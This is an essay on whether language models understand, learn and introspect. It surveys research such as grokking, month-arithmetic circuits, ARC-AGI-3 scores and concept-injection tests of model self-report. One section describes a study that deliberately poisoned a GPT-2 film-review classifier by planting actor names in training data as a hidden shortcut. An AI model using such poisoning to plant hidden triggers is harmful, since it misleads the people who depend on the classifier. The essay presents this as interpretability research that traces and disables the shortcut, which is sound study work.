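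He argues that the parrot cannot use "red" in reasoning. It does not treat "That's red" as implying that the thing is coloured, as following from its being scarlet, or as ruling out its being green. A person does all this, even if she could not state any of the rules. The squawk therefore means nothing to the parrot, although people can draw conclusions from it as they would from a gauge.

Teaching the parrot more labels would not help it understand them. With five hundred words, it would have five hundred separate responses. Brandom holds that no language could consist of reports alone, because a noise counts as a report only if it can serve as a reason for some further claim.

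The parrot has learned something, since training has lastingly improved its performance. So if Brandom is right, learning to apply a word correctly is not enough for having the concept. His argument is less convincing about animals that never speak, because it relies on Sellars's view that grasping a concept is mastering the use of a word. A wild bird might learn that red berries are ripe and that ripe berries burst easily, and so peck gently at the next red one it sees. It would be connecting red with other properties without any words. One could accept that concepts need such connections but deny that the connections have to be linguistic.

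### Can a language model give reasons?

A language model trained only on text has never responded to a red thing, but it will usually say that scarlet things are coloured and that nothing is red and green all over. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) explores how well Brandom's inferentialism fits such models. "Material" inferences, such as the step from "It is raining" to "The streets will be wet", are central to the theory. People accept them because of what the words mean, not because of the sentences' logical form. Written text is full of such inferences, so a network trained on it has plenty of examples to learn from.

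But Brandom also requires moves into a language from perception, and says that moves within the language would be "empty" without them. A text-only model therefore fails his standard, because it lacks the parrot's ability to respond to what it perceives. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* suggests that models which also process images, as many current models do, may fit the version of his theory that counts perception as part of a word's role.

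A model can connect claims that nobody has put together before, which suggests that it draws inferences. If a user writes that all glorps are scarlet and that she has a glorp in her pocket, the model can conclude that the thing in her pocket is not green. A trainer could teach a parrot to say "coloured" whenever it hears "red", but no list of trained responses like this could cover every new combination of claims.

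Brandom's followers have a reply that does not depend on how many inferences a model can draw. It starts from the idea that assertion is a kind of commitment, which Fenoglio took from Brandom. Brandom (2018) applies this idea to the most basic use of language in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow et al. (2025) argue that asserting something is an action for which the speaker must answer, and conclude that only moral agents can give and evaluate reasons. Most people deny that machines are moral agents.

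This reply confuses keeping track of commitments with being bound by one's own. Models do a fair amount of tracking. They can point out that a user's latest claim conflicts with an earlier one, and they can withdraw their own claims when someone shows that they lead to a contradiction. But nobody can hold a model responsible for a false claim as they would a witness.

Understanding "red" probably doesn't require this sort of responsibility. A four-year-old is hardly a moral agent, but she understands the word. Brandom could say that her parents hold her to her claims in small ways, for example by reminding her that a minute ago she called the same ball green. But users correct models in much the same way, so by this reply models would meet the requirement too. The demand for responsibility is a better explanation of why a model's testimony counts for less than a witness's than of why a model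 would lack a concept. Brandom also doesn't direct his theory against machines as such, since he lists the prospects of "artificial sapience" among the questions it might help with.

### What changes when a language model learns

Whatever a network learns through changes to its weights, in pre-training or post-training, is available in every later conversation.

A model can also learn from its context, the text it is working on, without any change to its weights. Suppose a user explains that in an invented language "tavo" means boat and the ending "-ri" marks the plural, then asks for the word for "boats". The model can answer "tavori" because its activations now depend on what she wrote. If she starts a new conversation without the explanation, it can no longer answer.

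Saved notes can make such lessons last. A coding assistant might write down that a project's tests fail unless the database is already running, and use the note when it returns to the project a week later. The network has not changed, but the system as a whole now performs better because of its earlier experience.

A deployed model's weights are fixed, so the network alone does not learn from its own experience, as some critics point out. But the coding assistant as a whole meets the ordinary definition of learning, since experience has caused a lasting change that improves its work. Learning within a context fits the definition less well because its effects last only as long as the context, although on a long task that may be days.

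Notes suit facts and instructions better than skills. A note saying "keep your weight forward" does not teach anyone to ski. Notes also help only if the network can already follow them. Changing the weights can build new skills, but further training can also damage old ones, so continuing to train a model while people use it carries risks.

Even if a model with fixed weights can no longer learn, it may still understand what it has already learned. A doctor who lost the ability to form new memories would forget each patient as soon as the visit ended and would gradually fall behind in her field, but she would still understand the medicine she learned before. A model with fixed weights may likewise be out of date, but that is a poor reason to deny that it understands anything.

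### An actor's name as a shortcut

The same improvement in a model's performance can come from memorised answers, a shortcut that happens to work on familiar cases, or a general procedure. The size of the improvement is therefore not enough to tell which of these the model has learned.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a shortcut in a model's training data so that they would know its source. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews, they replaced the actors' names so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They then tested the classifier on new reviews, each in three versions that differed only in the actor's name. The table gives the percentage it classified correctly.

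| Review | Original name | Name planted in positive reviews | Name planted in negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84% | 97% | 54% |
| Negative | 70% | 33% | 87% |

The classifier got only a third of negative reviews right when they contained the "positive" actor. When the names matched the reviews as they had in training, its accuracy was about 92%, compared with 77% with the original names. If Eshuijs and colleagues had tested it only on matching reviews, the gain from the shortcut would have looked like an improvement in reading.

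They traced the effect to a few attention heads, mostly in the last layers. (A head is a part of a layer that carries out its own attention step.) These heads receive information about the name from the network's first layer and push the output towards one label before the model has taken the whole review into account. To check this, they ran positive reviews with a neutral name, but copied in the activations that the "negative" actor's name would have produced in this circuit. Accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. Putting that actor's name in the reviews lowered it to about 64%, so the circuit accounts for a little over half of the effect. Disabling the heads greatly reduced the shortcut's influence and had little effect on the rest of the classification.

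The classifier combined the shortcut with some use of the review's other words, since otherwise it would have scored much lower than 54% on positive reviews with the "negative" name. When the planted names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, however, it relied on them almost completely and misclassified every review in which the name conflicted with the correct label. In a test with fewer planted names, accuracy still fell by four percentage points when only 80% of the reviews containing a name matched its label.

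Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, explain why this matters to someone relying on a model. They imagine a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling case. The model scored 95% on a test of diagnosis, but it could have done so largely through shortcuts. The doctor needs help because her case is unusual, and shortcuts are most likely to fail on unusual cases. She could look up how the model did on similar cases, but to identify those she would need to know what is wrong with the patient.

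Researchers can rule out some shortcuts by controlling a model's training data. Millière and Buckner describe a 2025 experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained models only on text in which every verb was next to its subject. The models still made verbs agree with their subjects in new sentences where many words separated the two. A model that had learned to make each verb agree with the neighbouring noun would have failed. This is generalisation in a demanding sense, because the grammatical rule and the shortcut give different results only in sentences of a kind the models had not been trained on.

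### From memorised sums to a procedure

A small network can move from memorised answers to a general procedure during a single training run. In *Grokking* (2022), Alethea Power and colleagues trained small transformers on tables of arithmetic with some entries missing. The networks soon gave correct answers for the entries they had seen but did badly on the rest. Long afterwards, with no new data, they began to get the missing entries right. According to Beckmann and Queloz's *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a researcher discovered the effect after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

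In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what one such network had learned. The network's task was modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 7 is 3, because the count starts again after 12. The network's clock had 113 hours, which gives 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add, and they trained it on about 30% of these pairs.

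The network had learned to turn numbers into angles and add the angles. On an ordinary clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 becomes 240 degrees and 7 becomes 210. Together they make 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. Adding angles restarts the count after 12 because a full turn ends where it began.

A network has no clock hand to turn, but it can represent an angle by its cosine and sine and combine two angles by multiplying and adding these. For numbers a and b,

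cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

where w is the angle for one hour, here 30 degrees. A similar formula gives the sine. The network then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. For 8 + 7, the answer 3 gives cos 360°, which is 1, while 2 and 4 each give about 0.87. On a clock with 113 hours, the answers next to the correct one would score 0.998, so a small disturbance could make the network choose one of them instead.

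Using several frequencies solves this problem. Suppose a second clock hand turns five times as fast, moving 150 degrees for each hour. On this hand, 2 and 4 are far from 3 and score −0.87. The wrong answers that score highest on it are 8 and 10, but these score badly on the slow hand. When the network adds the scores from both hands, 3 gets 2 points and no other answer gets more than 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied mostly used five frequencies.

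They also tracked the network during training. It first memorised the sums in its training set. The angle procedure then grew gradually, while the network still held the memorised answers and did badly on new sums. Training included a small penalty for large weights, which favoured the procedure because it needs less weight than thousands of separate answers. The score on new sums jumped only in the final stage, when the network lost the memorised answers. Beckmann and Queloz add that networks usually become simpler by some measures during this change, which bears on theories that treat understanding as compression.

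### How Llama adds months

These networks did only arithmetic, so studying them doesn't show how a language model works out which month comes six months after August. Llama-3.1-8B, a model that Meta released in 2024, arranges the months in a circle in its activations. It might therefore add months as the small network did, by moving around a circle with twelve positions.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports how a model works out which month comes six months after August. August is the eighth month, so the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in an ordinary sum. Later layers convert 14 into February. The model handles days of the week and hours of the day in the same way.

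Their best evidence comes from moving activations between questions. When they moved the activations that encode the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they moved activations from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, it tended to answer 14. (Sometimes it answered 114, perhaps because sums about months never need a hundreds digit.) If the model had been counting around a circle of twelve months, the activations at this stage would have been the same for a sum of 3 as for a sum of 15, since both lead to March. But the activations from the two questions produced different numbers.

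The addition depends heavily on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one part of a single layer. When Feucht and colleagues switched them off, accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24%. When they switched off all the others in that part instead, it fell only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups whose activity repeats at different intervals, including every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and each group calculates where the sum falls within its own interval. For 18 + 4, the group that repeats every 10 indicates a number ending in 2. Two neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model shifts some probability to neighbouring answers. The model is again using several frequencies to tell nearby answers apart, but in a form suited to counting in tens.

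The shared circuit is good evidence that the model did not learn months, days and hours as separate lists of answers. But the whole procedure is less reliable than its central step. With additions of up to one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of the questions about months, 92% of those about weekdays and 97% of those about hours. Most of its errors came when the answer passed the end of a cycle. Feucht and colleagues also examined wrong answers to questions with larger additions, such as "twenty months after October". In 63% of their interventions on these cases, the model had calculated the right sum (30 in this example) but failed to convert it into the right month.

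The study covered one model and did not establish how it converts sums into months or whether it uses the same circuit to count backwards. Steering the model's answers by changing these features alone took very large changes, which suggests that other parts of the network contribute. Still, testing only the model's answers could not have shown that it was adding correctly and then converting the sum to the wrong month.

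### Which rule did it learn?

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke raised a difficulty for any claim that someone has learned a rule, and it applies equally to the claim that such a network has learned addition. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines "quus" as an operation that gives the same answer as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum she has done fits both rules. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. Kripke asks what makes this answer, rather than 5, correct given what she meant by "plus" in the past. Her previous answers don't settle it, because some rule like quus will fit any finite list of answers.

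Testing can establish what Nanda's network outputs, because all 12,769 sums can be checked. Nobody can test Llama on every sum, but examining its internal workings helps. A network that computed quus would need a mechanism that treated numbers from 57 upwards differently, and researchers could look for it.

Kripke anticipated this kind of answer and objected that a mechanism shows at most what a system will do, whereas a rule determines what it ought to do. Llama often gives the wrong month for "twenty months after October". We could say that it follows the rule for adding months but makes mistakes, or that it perfectly follows a strange rule that departs from the calendar for large numbers. The circuit is the same on either description. To call the wrong month a mistake, we need an account of what the circuit is supposed to do, such as the theories that derive functions from learning.

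Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons*, draws on Wittgenstein and Brandom to argue that language models conform to regularities without following rules. But Kripke's puzzle was about people, whose past answers and brain workings don't determine whether they mean plus or quus either, so anyone who uses it against machines has to say what else people have. Kripke suggested that we count someone as meaning plus if her answers agree with those of a community that checks and corrects them. Brandom also appeals to social norms, though he explains them differently. On either view, the question for a language model, as for the four-year-old with her ball, is how far its exchanges with the people who correct it make it a participant in their practice.

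### Learning in unfamiliar games

The examples so far concern what networks learned in training. ARC-AGI-3, a test the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, measures how well a system learns after training, in unfamiliar situations. It consists of small turn-based games on a coloured grid, with no instructions. A player has to find out by experiment what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so it does not reward trying everything until something works. The foundation reports that people can solve all the games.

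When the test was released, the top AI score was 0.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to an April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Four months after the release, the foundation's page *Claude Opus 5* listed that model at 30.2%. In September, the foundation reported 62.7% for OpenAI's latest flagship in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Sceptics can no longer reasonably cite the test as evidence that language models hardly learn at all in unfamiliar surroundings, as they could in March, although 62.7% is still well short of the human level.

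The foundation published a second score for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes back its moves. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike. The 99.9% comes from its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. Such features generally control what stays in the context after many moves, for instance by replacing a long record with a summary. This matters in a game whose rules the player has to discover, because a model with fixed weights can use an earlier discovery only if some trace of it remains in the context.

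The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models' scores, so the 37-point difference between the two scores does not represent progress by the model. The 99.9% is also a real result, but it measures the model together with OpenAI's context management. If the notes in the coding assistant's files count as part of what it has learned, it would be inconsistent to ignore the software that preserves the information GPT-6 Astra gathers during a game.

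OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". The foundation was more cautious, and said it was not claiming that the model is artificial general intelligence, a system as broadly capable as a person. The foundation verifies scores on games that are not public, so a model is unlikely to have memorised them. Developers may still have trained their models on many similar games. A model might then start each new game with a good idea of what to try, as an experienced player does, but this would help it much less in a workplace or a laboratory than in games played on a coloured grid.

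## Self-monitoring: what a system can report about itself

A player in an unfamiliar game does better if it can tell what it has already learned and what it still needs to try. John McCarthy thought robots would need this kind of self-knowledge for ordinary work. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995), he imagined asking someone whether the president was standing or sitting right then. She can answer at once that she doesn't know and that thinking harder won't help, because she knows something about her own knowledge. A robot without this ability might search its memory for hours instead of getting the answer elsewhere, such as by making a phone call.

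McCarthy proposed that a robot should store sentences about its own mind alongside its sentences about the world. It could then reason about its beliefs and goals as it reasons about boxes and doors. The tide station monitors itself in a simpler way when it widens its margin of error. Philosophers disagree about what more human self-knowledge involves.

### Looking inward and looking outward

In *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), David Armstrong described introspection as self-scanning. One part of the brain scans another and produces beliefs about what it finds, much as vision produces beliefs about a room. The scanner is separate from the state it scans, so a scan can go wrong and leave someone mistaken about her own mind.

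David Rosenthal replaces the scan with a thought. A woman driving home may stop at a red light while thinking about something else. In his theory, she sees the light consciously only if she also has the thought that she is seeing it, and has not reached that thought by any inference she is aware of. This higher-order thought is usually unconscious. When it becomes conscious too, she is introspecting.

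*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) groups these theories together because both explain self-knowledge by states that represent other states. Other philosophers deny that people need a special faculty for self-knowledge. Peter Carruthers holds that people interpret themselves with the same abilities they use to interpret others. In a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. About 40% chose the pair on the far right, more than chose any other, but people explained their choice by the quality of the stockings rather than their position. They seem to have worked out a plausible reason for their choice, as they might have done for a stranger's.

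Dretske also rejected the idea that we know our own minds by looking inward. In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), he compared self-knowledge to learning how much petrol is in a tank by looking at the gauge. Someone learns that she is having an experience of red by looking at a red ball, not at anything in her head. She also needs the concept of an experience. A very young child may see the ball without knowing that she sees it, because she doesn't yet have the concept of seeing. On this view, a better internal sensor would not give her self-knowledge.

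### A monitor needs content too

All these theories start from creatures whose states already have content. Armstrong's scanner produces beliefs, Rosenthal's theory adds a thought, and Dretske's perceiver applies a concept. None of them explains how a state comes to be about something.

The tide station's error module shows why adding a monitor does not solve that problem. Its margin widens after a run of bad forecasts, so the margin carries information about the forecasting program. But storms make the forecasts bad, so the margin also carries information about storms. Information alone doesn't determine which of these the margin is about, just as it didn't determine whether the frog's cell signalled flies or bees. The natural reason to say the margin is about errors is that engineers installed the module to report them, but that reason relies on the module's function. A second module that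 monitored the first would raise the same question. A state needs something besides information to be about the sea, and a monitor needs the same thing to be about that state.

Singh and colleagues make a similar point with an imaginary rule inside a language model. Suppose that tampering with the model's activation vectors makes them longer, and that the rule prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeds a certain length. The message would be reliable, but the rule might only be responding to length. Researchers could test this with long vectors that nobody had tampered with and altered vectors of normal length. They could also check whether the rest of the system uses the rule's output as information about its own processing, for instance by expressing more doubt in its answers.

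Monitoring can still help a system acquire content indirectly. If the station used its record of errors to correct the forecasting program, the corrections could give the program's states new functions, just as getting sick gave the jay's states new functions. But those functions would come from the corrections, which a teacher could supply just as well.

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) argue from basic physics, in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, that no finite system can observe enough about itself to describe its own workings completely. By "representation" they mean only a description encoded as data. If part of a system reads m bits, building that part takes more than m bits' worth of components, so it cannot read enough to count its own components. Another part cannot count them for it, because that part cannot access everything the first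 part reads. Adding more layers of monitors does not remove the problem.

Fields and colleagues conclude that self-knowledge is "fundamentally confabulatory", in people as well as in machines. The theorem supports a weaker conclusion, because a system can be right about one of its states without a complete description of itself, just as a driver can know she is low on petrol without a complete description of her car. Since the theorem applies to every physical system, it also cannot show that people have a kind of self-knowledge that machines lack.

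### What would count as introspection

A language model can learn from its training text to sound introspective without examining anything. To separate the two, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, requires a model's description of one of its internal states to meet four criteria:

1. **Accuracy.** The description is correct.
2. **Grounding.** The description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer is right, but it may say so only because its developers trained it to.
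3. **Internality.** The influence does not pass through text the model has already written. A model that notices its earlier replies were strange and concludes that someone has manipulated it has learned this by reading.
4. **Metacognitive representation.** The model registers the state before reporting it. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it is inclined to write "love", and asks what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and then give in to the inclination. The answer would be true, but the model would not have recognised anything about itself until it wrote the word.

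Lindsey admits he has no direct test for the fourth criterion. Instead, he tests it indirectly by asking models whether they notice an unexpected thought, since an inclination to write "love" does not by itself produce the answer "yes".

Privileged access is a related requirement. A hungry person can usually tell that she is hungry without observing her own behaviour, whereas others have to go by what she says and does. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) defines a strict version for language models. A model has strict privileged access to a quantity if it can reliably recover that quantity from its internal states, but an observer who knows only its input and output texts cannot.

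Singh and colleagues agree that introspection requires privileged access but argue that this isn't enough. A model that classifies a film review as negative uses its own activations to do so, and nobody would call this introspection. They therefore also require "second-order computation", in which the report comes from a state that represents something about another state. This requirement is close to Lindsey's fourth criterion and has been the hardest to test in experiments.

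### Temperature, grammar and self-prediction

Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan reported in 2025 that a language model could identify its own sampling temperature after writing a sentence. Temperature, T, is a setting that controls how predictable the choice of tokens is. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged, while a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.75 and 0.25. Higher temperatures therefore tend to produce stranger text.

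Siyuan Song and colleagues objected that the model was judging its temperature from the style of its text. Aoki and colleagues recount that the model generally reported a high temperature when told to write a "crazy" sentence and a low one when told to write a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting was. Another model given the same prompt and sentence could estimate the temperature just as accurately.

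The objection is convincing because the software applies the temperature after the network has calculated its probabilities, so the setting can affect the network only through the tokens that the software picks. A report of the temperature therefore fails the internality criterion. People sometimes learn about themselves this way too, as when someone notices that she has read the same page three times and concludes that she is tired, but anyone watching her could have reached the same conclusion.

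In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald tested whether language models have privileged access to their own grammatical knowledge. A model can show that it knows a grammatical rule by giving "The keys to the cabinet are here" a higher probability than the same sentence with "is", or by answering a direct question about which sentence is grammatical. If it answers by introspection, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. Across 21 open models, both methods gave accurate results, but the researchers found no evidence of this closer match. The models may have answered from what they had learned about English rather than by introspection.

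Other experiments have been more favourable. Felix Binder and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict properties of their own replies, and each model did this better than another model with equivalent information about it. But the model might be simulating its own reply, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge. If asked whether its answer to a question would begin with a vowel, it could work out the answer internally and then check the first letter. Singh and colleagues accept that such a simulation would give the model privileged access, because an observer could not recover the reply from the prompt, but they say that it requires no representation of the model's own processing. A person who predicts her restaurant order by imagining the menu may be doing much the same.

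Singh and colleagues consider an experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) the best-controlled positive result in this field. Plunkett's group trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices, such as which flat or refrigerator to buy, on behalf of 100 imaginary people. The researchers randomly set how much each person cared about each of five features. The training examples contained the choices but not these weights.

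In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each feature. The models' answers correlated with the weights that drove their choices, at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. The same models without the training could not guess those weights (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01). Further training in accurate self-report raised the correlations to about 0.75 on kinds of choice that this further training had not covered.

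Because the weights were random, the models could not have relied on common sense, and they had no record of their earlier choices. But Plunkett and colleagues note that the models may have looked up facts about their preferences that were stored during training. Similarly, a person may know that she cares more about price than colour without observing herself choosing. This would still be self-knowledge, but of a lasting trait rather than a present state.

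### Reading and controlling activations

Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could classify sentences by the activations they produce in it. They trained a probe on the model's activations for sentences about morally acceptable and unacceptable actions, and used the probe's readings to label each sentence. They then showed the model some labelled sentences and asked it to predict the labels of new ones. Its success seemed to show that it could monitor the activations behind the labels.

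But the labels also depended on what the sentences said. "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" and the same sentence with "hated" differ morally, so the model could have predicted the labels from the text alone. Singh and colleagues tested this by shuffling the moral labels before training the probe. The probe still found a direction in the model's activations, but that direction no longer matched a difference in meaning. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always choosing the more common label.

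In another version of the task, Ji-An and colleagues took their labels from the direction in which the model's activations varied most. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict these labels from the word vectors before any layer had processed them, and it did at least as well as the model.

They found the same problem in an experiment by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026). For a question such as "What is the capital of France?", with misleading evidence for Rome, that team measured how strongly the model's activations favoured each answer, sorted the measurements into three groups and asked the model to predict the group. Llama-3-70B predicted the group correctly 46% of the time for the true answer and 54% for the false one. A classifier that received only the initial vectors for "France" and "Rome" scored 50% and 55%, perhaps because some names are more common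 than others.

These controls show that the models could have succeeded without introspection, but they don't rule it out. The task with shuffled labels is particularly hard, because an arbitrary direction in activation space need not correspond to anything worth monitoring. People would probably do badly too if asked to report the activity of an arbitrary combination of neurons in their own brains.

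Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could control their activations, but Aoki and colleagues point out that a model can produce "moral" activations just by writing a kind sentence. To rule this out, they made the model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, a probe measured a property of the activations, such as how positive the sentiment was, and returned a score from 0 to 100. The model had to maximise the score without being told what it measured. Positive sentiment raised the score in some sessions, negative sentiment raised it in others, and some sessions used random scores.

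A model that could control the property should have moved its activations in opposite directions in the first two kinds of session. Instead, the activations measured halfway through the network on neutral sentences from film reviews became more positive in all three kinds of session. Across four models and three sets of sentences, Aoki and colleagues found some statistically significant effects, but they were small and inconsistent.

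Lindsey found that Claude models represented aquariums more strongly when he told them to think about aquariums while copying out an unrelated sentence. But his prompt named the concept, so the models could follow it without discovering anything about their activations. This control did not require privileged access as Aoki and colleagues define it. Their own test was much harder, and a system that fails it might still be able to report its states accurately.

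### Injecting a concept

In his main experiment, Lindsey created a known internal state in a model and then asked the model about it. To make a vector for "dust", for example, he recorded the model's activations as he asked it to tell him about dust, and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one. On some trials he replaced the activations a at one layer with a + αv, where v is the dust vector and α sets the strength of the injection. Since the prompt never mentioned dust, an observer who saw only the prompt could not know which concept he had injected.

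A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent reply, reported an injected thought before naming the concept, and named it correctly. With the concept injected at the best strength, about two-thirds of the way through the network, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported an injected thought. That is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which is still too low for guessing to explain the successes.

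The remaining trials failed in various ways. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought, although the injection had influenced its words: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections overwhelmed the model. After a strong injection of "dust", it described seeing a speck of dust. Injections at later layers sometimes led it to write the word before remarking that this was odd, which fails the internality criterion.

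Lindsey also checked whether the injections made the model more likely to say "yes" in general. He injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", and the model did not say "yes" more often. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought because this let it mention the injected word, so he told it that it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing. It still reported the injection 18% of the time.

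When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, the injection raised its rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the concept. Models that had been pre-trained but not post-trained did no better than chance, because they reported injections about as often when there were none as when there were.

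### When a longer prompt changes the answer

Lindsey works at Anthropic, and outside researchers cannot inject vectors into Claude. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an Alibaba model that anyone can download. They injected a concept while the model processed the opening exchange of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking the model whether one had occurred. The model could therefore detect the injection only through results stored from earlier tokens.

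They measured the probability that the model would answer "yes". With a short prompt, this was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. They then added the summary of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how stored results could give a model information about its earlier states. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one. If the added text had only made the model more willing to say "yes", both figures would have risen substantially. "No" was still the more likely answer.

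However, an accurate explanation doesn't seem to have been essential. When the prompt falsely stated that the researchers had retrained the model's weights, and the same document was included, the average of the model's accuracy on trials with and without an injection was 84%, compared with 70% when the prompt described the injection correctly. The model also reached 84% when the prompt asked vaguely whether some concept seemed prominent and added meaningless filler text. A model could answer that vague question because a concept was active, without recognising that anybody had put it there. On Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document instead lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%.

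Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked Qwen to identify the injected concept from a numbered list of nine. When they read the prediction from a late layer, the explanatory document raised the mutual information between the injected and predicted concepts from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification would have given log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. With the best prompt for this task, the mutual information reached 1.66 bits. Under that prompt, the model nearly always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread", a pattern that random noise could not produce.

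This does not show that the model recognised the concept as an injection. With the prompts that gave the most information about the concept, detection was no better than chance. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2026) argue that a concept can still influence the model's choices after the injection has ended, even if the model hasn't noticed it, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. Lederman and Mahowald also find that models can detect that something is unusual without identifying it, and then guess a common word.

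The activations in Qwen's middle and late layers often favoured "yes" much more strongly than its final answer did. Uzay Macar and colleagues (2026) found a possible explanation in Google's Gemma 3 27B. By default, certain features in that model promote a negative answer, and evidence of an injection has to suppress them before the model answers "yes". Removing the activation directions associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it has no information about an injection, just as its claims to have feelings are weak evidence that it has any.

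### Tampering, or something unusual?

In Lindsey's experiment, the model was in an unusual state on every trial with an injection. Singh and colleagues tested whether the model's reports depended on the injection or on the unusual state. They added trials without an injection, in which the prompt instead stated that the model was obsessed with a concept and had to mention it constantly. A model that monitored its activations for tampering should not have reported an injection on these trials.

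Gemma 3 27B never reported an injection on trials with neither an injection nor the insistent prompt. It reported one on 10.9% of trials with a real injection and on 48.5% of trials with the insistent prompt. At least for this model, reporting an injection was a better sign of the insistent prompt than of a real injection.

Singh and colleagues then allowed the models to answer that someone had altered the prompt. The table gives Llama-3.1-70B's answers for one wording of the question, as percentages. (A few answers were invalid.)

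| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Altered prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66 | 12 | 22 |
| Injected a concept | 22 | 40 | 38 |
| Altered the prompt | 55 | 17 | 28 |

The model usually detected that something had happened after an injection, but it was almost as likely to attribute this to the prompt as to the injection. It still answered "injection" more than twice as often after a real injection as after an altered prompt, so its answers carried some information about the difference. With another wording, it performed close to chance.

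The model missed many altered prompts, which is odd because it only had to read the insistent sentences in them. Some of its errors may therefore have come from misunderstanding the question rather than from failing to monitor its activations. Even so, Singh and colleagues have shown that success in a two-option experiment is not enough to establish that a model monitors its own states. They do not claim that models lack the ability, and they think training could probably teach models to tell the two kinds of interference apart.

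Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that they claimed only that a model can report an intervention, not that they had shown second-order monitoring. They have not tested whether the signal they found in Qwen distinguishes an injection from an altered prompt.

Two of Lindsey's other experiments help answer the objection in Claude's case. In one, he injected a concept such as "bread" while the models read an unrelated sentence. They could often name the concept when he asked about their thoughts, and could still copy out the sentence correctly when he asked for that instead, so they had not simply mistaken the injection for text.

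In the other, he inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called it an accident. If he had also injected "bread" into the activations that came before the word, the model tended to accept the word as its own. It must therefore have been using its earlier activations and not just the visible text. If it had only been detecting anything unusual, the second interference should have made it more likely to reject the word. But the model may only have found the word less surprising because a related concept was already active, which would not require it to represent its own intentions.

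The evidence therefore supports privileged access to some injected states, at least in a few models and under favourable prompts. It doesn't yet show that these models represent their states as their own. All the models in these injection experiments date from 2024 or 2025, and the two most capable models Lindsey tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, did best, so newer models may do better. Injections are also artificial and never occur in ordinary use, where users are more likely to ask a model how it reached an answer.

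### How Claude adds 36 and 59

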